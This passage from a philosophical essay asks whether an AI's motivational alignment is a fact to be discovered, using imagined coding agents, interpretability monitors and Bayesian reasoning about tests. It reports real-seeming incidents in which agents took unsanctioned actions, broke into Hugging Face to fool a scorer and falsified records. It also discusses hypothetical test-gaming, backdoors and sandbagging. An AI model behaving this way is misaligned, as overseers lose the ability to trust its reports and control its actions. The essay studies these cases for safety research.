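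In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team will put less effort into explaining networks completely and more into safety work that could pay off within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

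This shift matters to the philosophical dispute because a monitor can be useful without settling it. If a certain description of a model's activity usually comes before sabotage, a company has reason to interrupt the model when that description appears, whether or not it reflects a real intention. But representationalists who hoped that full knowledge of the mechanism would soon reveal what models want will have to wait longer.

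### Whether internals can replace interpretation

Each of these experiments used behaviour to find out what an internal state meant. Friedman and Duede argue that this is unavoidable. They criticise attempts to carry out what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability by checking an internal state against a list of the features of beliefs or desires, and calling it a belief or desire if it matches.

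One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Both can guide what a person says and fit in with their other views, so using a probe to find a state that does these things doesn't show which of the two it is. To find out, a researcher has to vary the setting, the evidence and the stakes and see how the state changes. Similarly, a probe for truth might be detecting what most experts believe, if the two coincide in its training examples.

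Another example concerns intention. Researchers who studied a model's internal activity while it wrote a rhyming couplet found that it had picked a word for the end of the line in advance. But another suitable word also affected how the model wrote the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model hadn't committed to the word it had picked, as a person with an intention would. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan open and let it influence how they carry out the first. They think researchers would need to see how the model acts in richer surroundings before deciding between these readings.

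The general argument comes from neuroscience. Nobody could work out from an ostrich feather alone that some birds fly, or that feathers help them fly. Biologists also misunderstood how certain electric fish process signals until they watched the fish hunt. They had been applying signals to the whole fish, similar to those other fish use to communicate. Once they saw that prey produces much narrower signals, they tried those and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

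Researchers may be able to learn things from a system's internals that they haven't already learned from its behaviour, even though, as Friedman and Duede point out, they usually need behaviour to work out what a pattern of activity represents. People calibrate a thermometer with melting ice and boiling water, then use it to measure temperatures they can't check any other way. Similarly, researchers could look for a state in the coding agent that differs when it learns that a separate copy of the test decides its score, and check that suppressing this state stops the copy from affecting what the agent does. They could then read the state during ordinary sessions, in which wanting the test to pass and wanting the score lead to the same edits.

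The reading would support one goal over the other where the agent's present behaviour supported neither. Researchers would use it to predict what the agent would do if it could get the pass or the score but not both, so an interpretivist could accept it as evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen. It would be most valuable when the real test was too dangerous to run, but that is also when the calibration is least reliable. A state that marks an interest in scores during harmless experiments might mean something else in an agent that has a chance to escape control, and researchers still lack the confidently labelled cases of deception they would need to check this.

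Block's machine shows a limit of this method. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, no calibration against their behaviour could reveal that one has a goal and the other doesn't. Researchers could open both and describe every difference between them, including how each would respond to an edit, but whether the systems differ in what they want would still depend on which theory of wanting is correct. Williams will say that they do, and an interpretivist who looks only at behaviour will disagree.

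Friedman and Duede's examples show how much researchers can learn from behaviour alone. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then watched whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. Both their answers and their choices often changed after the models had debated the question or read about it. The researchers found this effect of long conversations without examining the models' internals or deciding whether the models had beliefs. But Friedman and Duede admit that a result in one setting may not hold in another, and studying internals could help explain when it will.

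They recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Researchers can test a claim about an internal goal this way by reading the agent's internal state, committing to a prediction of what the agent will do in a situation unlike any they used to interpret that state, and then running the experiment. Suppose the Sokoban agent has a state that represents its aim. If that state pointed to an unusual kind of square and the agent then pushed its boxes there, luck would be a poor explanation.

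## Whether motivational alignment is a fact to be discovered

A prediction that survives a severe test is good evidence about an agent's aims. But someone who asks whether an AI has the right aims also needs to know what would make the answer true, and the positions disagree about that. Three imagined coding agents show where the positions agree and disagree.

### Three coding agents

Agent A has an inner state that represents the programmer having working software. This state guides everything A does, and A behaves well in every possible situation.

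Agent B does exactly what A does in every test anyone can run. But if B were sure nobody would check, it would rewrite the programmer's tests to get a higher score.

Agent C does what A does in every possible situation but works differently inside. C represents an imaginary inspector's approval and picks whatever action it expects the inspector to approve of. It is certain that the inspector approves of exactly what A would do, and no evidence could change this belief. If the programmer asks C what it wants, it answers "working software", because A would say that.

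Alignment researchers worry about agents like B and have built rough imitations of them. Smith and colleagues discuss models trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, so they behave well in any test that omits it. But such a model may have only a reflex and no hidden aim. B's bad behaviour, by contrast, depends on whether B could gain by it, which gives an observer a reason to attribute a hidden aim to B.

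### Telling A from B

Let *T* be the situations in which people can test an agent, and *S* all possible situations, including those in *T*. Writing π for an agent's policy, as before,

π_A = π_B throughout *T*, but not throughout *S*

π_A = π_C throughout *S*

Interpretivists hold that an agent's goals depend on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. B's policy differs from A's, so the best interpretation of B can differ too. We can predict what B would do unobserved by assuming that it wants a high score and behaves well while someone might check, but not by assuming that it wants working software.

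A functionalist can reach the same conclusion by asking what the agents' states would cause. Believing that nobody will check would lead B, but not A, to tamper with the tests, so the states that guide them play different causal roles. A representationalist would say that B has a state that represents its score and drives its behaviour even while B is passing tests. Belrose and Pope can tell the two agents apart for the same reason interpretivists can.

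None of these positions implies that passing every test makes an AI motivationally aligned. B could fool an interpretivist and a representationalist equally well, and both could later say they had been wrong about it.

The interpretivist's argument needs some care, because an interpreter may treat rare departures from a pattern as mistakes. Suppose B makes a million choices and departs from A's behaviour in 100 of them. By the formula used earlier for Dennett's patterns, listing those exceptions takes about 1,470 bits, so adding a sentence about what B secretly wants gives a shorter description. If B departs only three times, the list takes about 59 bits, enough for seven letters, and the sentence would be longer than the list. An interpreter who counted only those million choices would do better to call the three departures errors, however much damage they did.

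So the goals an interpretivist assigns to B depend on which situations count. If likely situations count for more, an agent that rarely gets a chance to cheat may be assigned A's goals. Lederman and Mahowald's version of interpretivism handles B better, because it also counts circumstances that never arise. An interpreter can then consider thousands of variations on the same opportunity and predict B's choices in all of them from the hidden aim.

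### Telling A from C

A and C would act the same way in every situation, so anyone who thinks that goals depend only on an agent's policy must conclude that they want the same thing. Dennett would say this, and so would functionalists who define a goal's role only by inputs and outputs. On their view, the imaginary inspector is just part of how C wants working software.

To say that C wants something else, a theorist has to look at its internal structure. A functionalist who counts processing as part of a goal's role could point out that C's aim affects its behavior only through a belief about the inspector, so editing that belief would change what C does. Lewis required an interpretation to fit a system's internal workings, so he could also distinguish C from A. A representationalist could say that A's guiding state is about software and C's is about approval.

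But a representationalist needs a theory of content that supports this, and some theories don't. On a theory of causal use, C's state would represent working software, because the state drives C towards working software in every possible situation, unless content also depends on how C uses the state in its own processing. A teleological theorist would look at C's training. The inspector is imaginary and has never approved of anything, so the inspector's approval can't be why training strengthened the state. Training might have strengthened it because it led to working software. So finding the word "inspector" attached to something inside C wouldn't settle what C wants.

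### Whether the difference between A and C matters

As long as neither A nor C changes, it doesn't matter for safety which one a company runs, because C would never do any harm that A wouldn't do.

Developers keep training real models, so the models change. C behaves well only because it is certain about the inspector. If further training weakened that certainty but left A's aim intact, C might start to pursue approval in ways that A never would. An interpretivist can reply that the retrained C is a new system with a new policy, or can count retraining as one of the possible situations, in which case C was never equivalent to A. Both replies are consistent, but a developer about to retrain a model would like to know beforehand which kind of agent it is, and would have to look inside the model to find out.

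The difference also affects trust, though less than it might seem. C tells the programmer that it wants working software. If C really wants approval, this is false, and C says it only because the inspector would approve. The programmer has a false belief about C, but will never make a bad decision because of it. Being misled in this way matters only to someone who wanted C to care about their software, since someone who only needs to rely on C loses nothing.

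Praise depends more on motives. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because honesty is good for business, and thought that such conduct has no moral worth. Most such shopkeepers resemble B, since they would overcharge people if it paid, and that may be why we hesitate to praise them. A shopkeeper who is certain that God punishes every overcharge is closer to C. He would never cheat anyone, yet many people would admire him less than one who cared about his customers. If that reaction is right, a good motive is more than a disposition to behave well. But we can decide whether to use a coding agent without deciding whether it deserves admiration.

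### What each position implies

In the table, "testing" means observing what an AI does and says, without examining its internals.

| Position | Is there a fact about whether an AI has the right goals? | Could it stay hidden from all testing? | Could it be indeterminate? | What would count as finding it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretivism based on behaviour | Yes, and it depends on what the AI does and would do | From every test people can run, but not from every possible test | Yes, if rival interpretations do equally well | An interpretation that keeps predicting well in new and varied situations |
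| Functionalism with roles defined by behaviour | Yes, and it depends on which roles the AI's states play | From every test people can run, but not from every possible test | Yes, if the AI fits a role only partly | Changing the AI's beliefs and obstacles one at a time and seeing what it does |
| Functionalism with roles that include processing | Yes, and it depends partly on how the AI produces its behaviour | Yes | Yes, if the AI fits a role only partly | Finding the states that play the roles and seeing what happens when they change |
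| Representationalism | Yes, and it depends on what the AI's inner states represent and drive | Yes | Yes, if the content of a state is vague | Finding a state that drives behaviour and showing what it represents |
| Goal reductionism | Only a fact about behaviour, which goal-talk sorts into categories | From every test people can run, but not from every possible test | Yes, because goals are always somewhat fuzzy | Studying the training data and behaviour in likely situations |
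| Role-play | Yes, but about the character the AI is playing | Yes, if nobody prompts the AI to play a dangerous character | Yes, until the record settles which character it is | Learning which characters the AI plays and what makes it switch |
| Fictionalism | Not literally, though some attributions suit the AI better than others | The behaviour that makes an attribution suitable could | Yes, if two attributions suit it equally well | Nothing could show that it literally has the right goals |

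Chalmers's quasi-desires would get the same answers as interpretivism.

Every position allows for some indeterminacy, but there can still be a fact about alignment, because it can be definite that an AI lacks the right goal even if it has no other goal that anyone could state exactly. For example, there may be no fact about exactly what the agent that rewrote its test wanted, but it could be quite definite that it didn't want working software.

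### Whether interpretivism turns motives into behaviour

Critics can argue that interpretivism removes the distinction between motivational and behavioural alignment. If an AI's motives depend entirely on its policy, a developer who could guarantee the right behaviour in every possible situation would have no further work to do on its motives. Good motives also seem unable to explain good behaviour. Saying that A repaired the code because it wanted working software would only mean that the repair fits a pattern of such repairs.

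An interpretivist can answer that people usually call an AI behaviourally aligned because it has acted acceptably so far. B meets that standard but has the wrong goal. Even across every possible situation, acceptable behaviour and good motives need not go together. Christiano's assistant has the right motive but buys the wrong fruit because it misunderstood what the person wanted.

The reverse can happen too. Imagine an agent that always finds several acceptable repairs and picks the one that will make the programmer most dependent on it. Each repair would be unobjectionable, but an interpreter who noticed the pattern would attribute to the agent an aim that the programmer never endorsed. This can happen because we can judge whether behaviour is acceptable one action at a time, while an interpreter finds motives by comparing many actions.

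We also learn something from the interpretivist's explanations. If we are told that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that other knocks would also have broken it. If we are told that A repaired the code because it wanted working software, we learn that A would have tried something else had that repair failed, but not why A is like this.

I think the critics are therefore right about less than they claim.

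Interpretivism removes the difference between A and C but keeps the one between A and B, which is the difference developers need to predict what an AI will do.

### Whether a useful attribution can support trust

Some realists would add that an attribution which is merely useful gives nobody a reason to trust an AI in situations it hasn't met. Bayes' rule shows why this is tempting. After a series of tests, the odds that an agent is A and not B are

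P(A | passes) / P(B | passes) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(passes | A) / P(passes | B)]

Both agents pass every test, so the last ratio is 1 and the test results don't change the odds of A over B. This would be true even if "It wants working software" correctly predicted a million test results.

Real schemers might be less careful than B. Suppose one misbehaves whenever it mistakes a test for real use, and this happens independently in one test out of ten. It has only a 12% chance of passing 20 tests, so 20 passes multiply the odds in favour of A by about eight. If it makes this mistake in only one test out of a thousand, 20 passes multiply the odds by just 1.02, and developers would need about 2,100 passes to multiply them by eight. The strength of the evidence from testing therefore depends on how often a model recognises a test.

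Developers and evaluators already disagree about this in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In nine of those runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training would make the newer models more like A, whereas greater awareness of being evaluated might only make them more like B. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises the same doubt about companies' alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training just taught models to game them.

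This is a good argument against trusting a record of passed tests, but it doesn't count against interpretivism in particular. A representationalist who has found A's inner aim must also assume that it will keep driving A's behaviour in new situations, and the evidence for that comes from situations people have already studied. The hospital planner showed how misleading an inner objective can be. An interpretivist can use a model's internals and training as evidence of what it would do in untested situations. Both need some reason to expect the pattern to continue. A fictionalist needs one too, but can't find it in the AI's goal, because on that view the AI doesn't literally have one.

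Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several such reasons to conclude that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in its models. The reasons are Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, the particular training these models went through, and the results of its alignment assessment. By Anthropic's account, each of these supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. If models often recognise tests, that could weaken both the assessment and the lessons from earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

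### Investigating motives without a theory of them

Investigators can study the same AI incident without first agreeing on what alignment is. AISI (2026) defines alignment by behaviour, as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic, writing about the same incident, asked what the model's behaviour revealed about its alignment, as if alignment were something behind the behaviour.

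Other investigators also mix the vocabularies. In a June progress report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates risks from advanced AI, grades incidents partly by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models seek to appear successful, but attributes much of their behaviour to a "kludge of motivations". An interpretivist could accept that the models seek to appear successful, and a goal reductionist could accept that a kludge of motivations produces much of their behaviour.

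*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's account of a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed incidents of hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration and denied that they were "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Both explanations can be true, since a misconfiguration can explain why a model was able to reach outside systems and a goal can explain what it did once it could.

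### The motive behind the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The Decoder also reports METR's view that investigations of serious incidents should ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

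Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

The evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Well before the break-in, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got an answer and would reject one obtained in an unintended way. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately. Given these beliefs, information about the scorer would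 have been far more useful to them than stolen answers. Wijk and colleagues could infer what the agents wanted because the written reasoning showed what the agents believed, which is usually unknown.

They also found signs of other motives. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought the shared research would be useful and because they were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. But the agents doing the recruiting looked for others with little budget left, and told some that they had no score to lose because they had already seen an answer. Those recruits had little to lose by helping the group, so their choices are weak evidence that they cared more about the group than about their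 scores.

In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering their own transcripts wanted to trick the scorer, not people. Those stated reasons are less alarming than a wish to escape human oversight would have been. But about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsified records, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

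The investigation couldn't establish what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and the agreed scope excluded both whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse and how training had produced the behaviour. The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI hadn't implemented the check they feared, and the answers they already had would have passed. It would have been especially informative to tell a new copy of the model this and see what it did if it believed it. If it wanted a passing score, it should submit its answer and lose interest in Hugging Face. If it wanted to help its peers, it should tell them the news. If it carried on with the attack, its behaviour would need a different explanation.

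An interpretivist can accept the conclusion of Wijk and colleagues as the best interpretation so far, and would want that experiment run to check it. A functionalist would be impressed that a false belief about the scorer led the agents to act in ways that made sense only given that belief, because part of a goal's role is to combine with beliefs in producing action. A representationalist would find explicit representations of an aim in the written reasoning, but would still need evidence that those sentences drove the agents' actions and left out nothing important.

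Belrose and Pope could accept the motive as a description of the agents' behaviour and would look for its source in training. Someone who favours the role-play account would point to the messages. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, and they may have been continuing the story they found there. A fictionalist can use the conclusion to plan better safeguards without believing that any agent literally wanted anything.

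### Judging risk by what models can do

In October 2026, METR published a judgement that depends much less on motives. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

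METR had reasoned similarly before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR already included limited capabilities in the case that sabotage was unlikely. In March 2026, reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being evaluated might weaken alignment tests, but was somewhat reassured by several weeks of public use without a major incident.

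Proponents of all the positions can accept an argument from limited capabilities. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it makes no difference whether it has a represented aim, a pattern of behaviour that resembles one or a character that talks as if it had one. Proponents of all the positions can also accept Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about alignment, although an interpretivist would read these as doubts about what the models would do if they were more capable, and a representationalist might read them as doubts about the models' inner states as well.

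But motives still matter when evaluators judge what a model can do. A capability test measures a model's ability only if the model tries, and DeepSeek R1 often didn't try in the arithmetic test described earlier. Anthropic therefore has to argue separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without evaluators knowing. That argument has to assume something about whether the models were trying, or at least about how they would behave if doing badly were rewarded.

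The argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker as models become more capable. Once a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, an interpretivist would need to know what it would do given a real opportunity, and nobody can safely test that. A representationalist would look for the answer in the model's internals, using methods that researchers had so far been able to check only on harmless cases.
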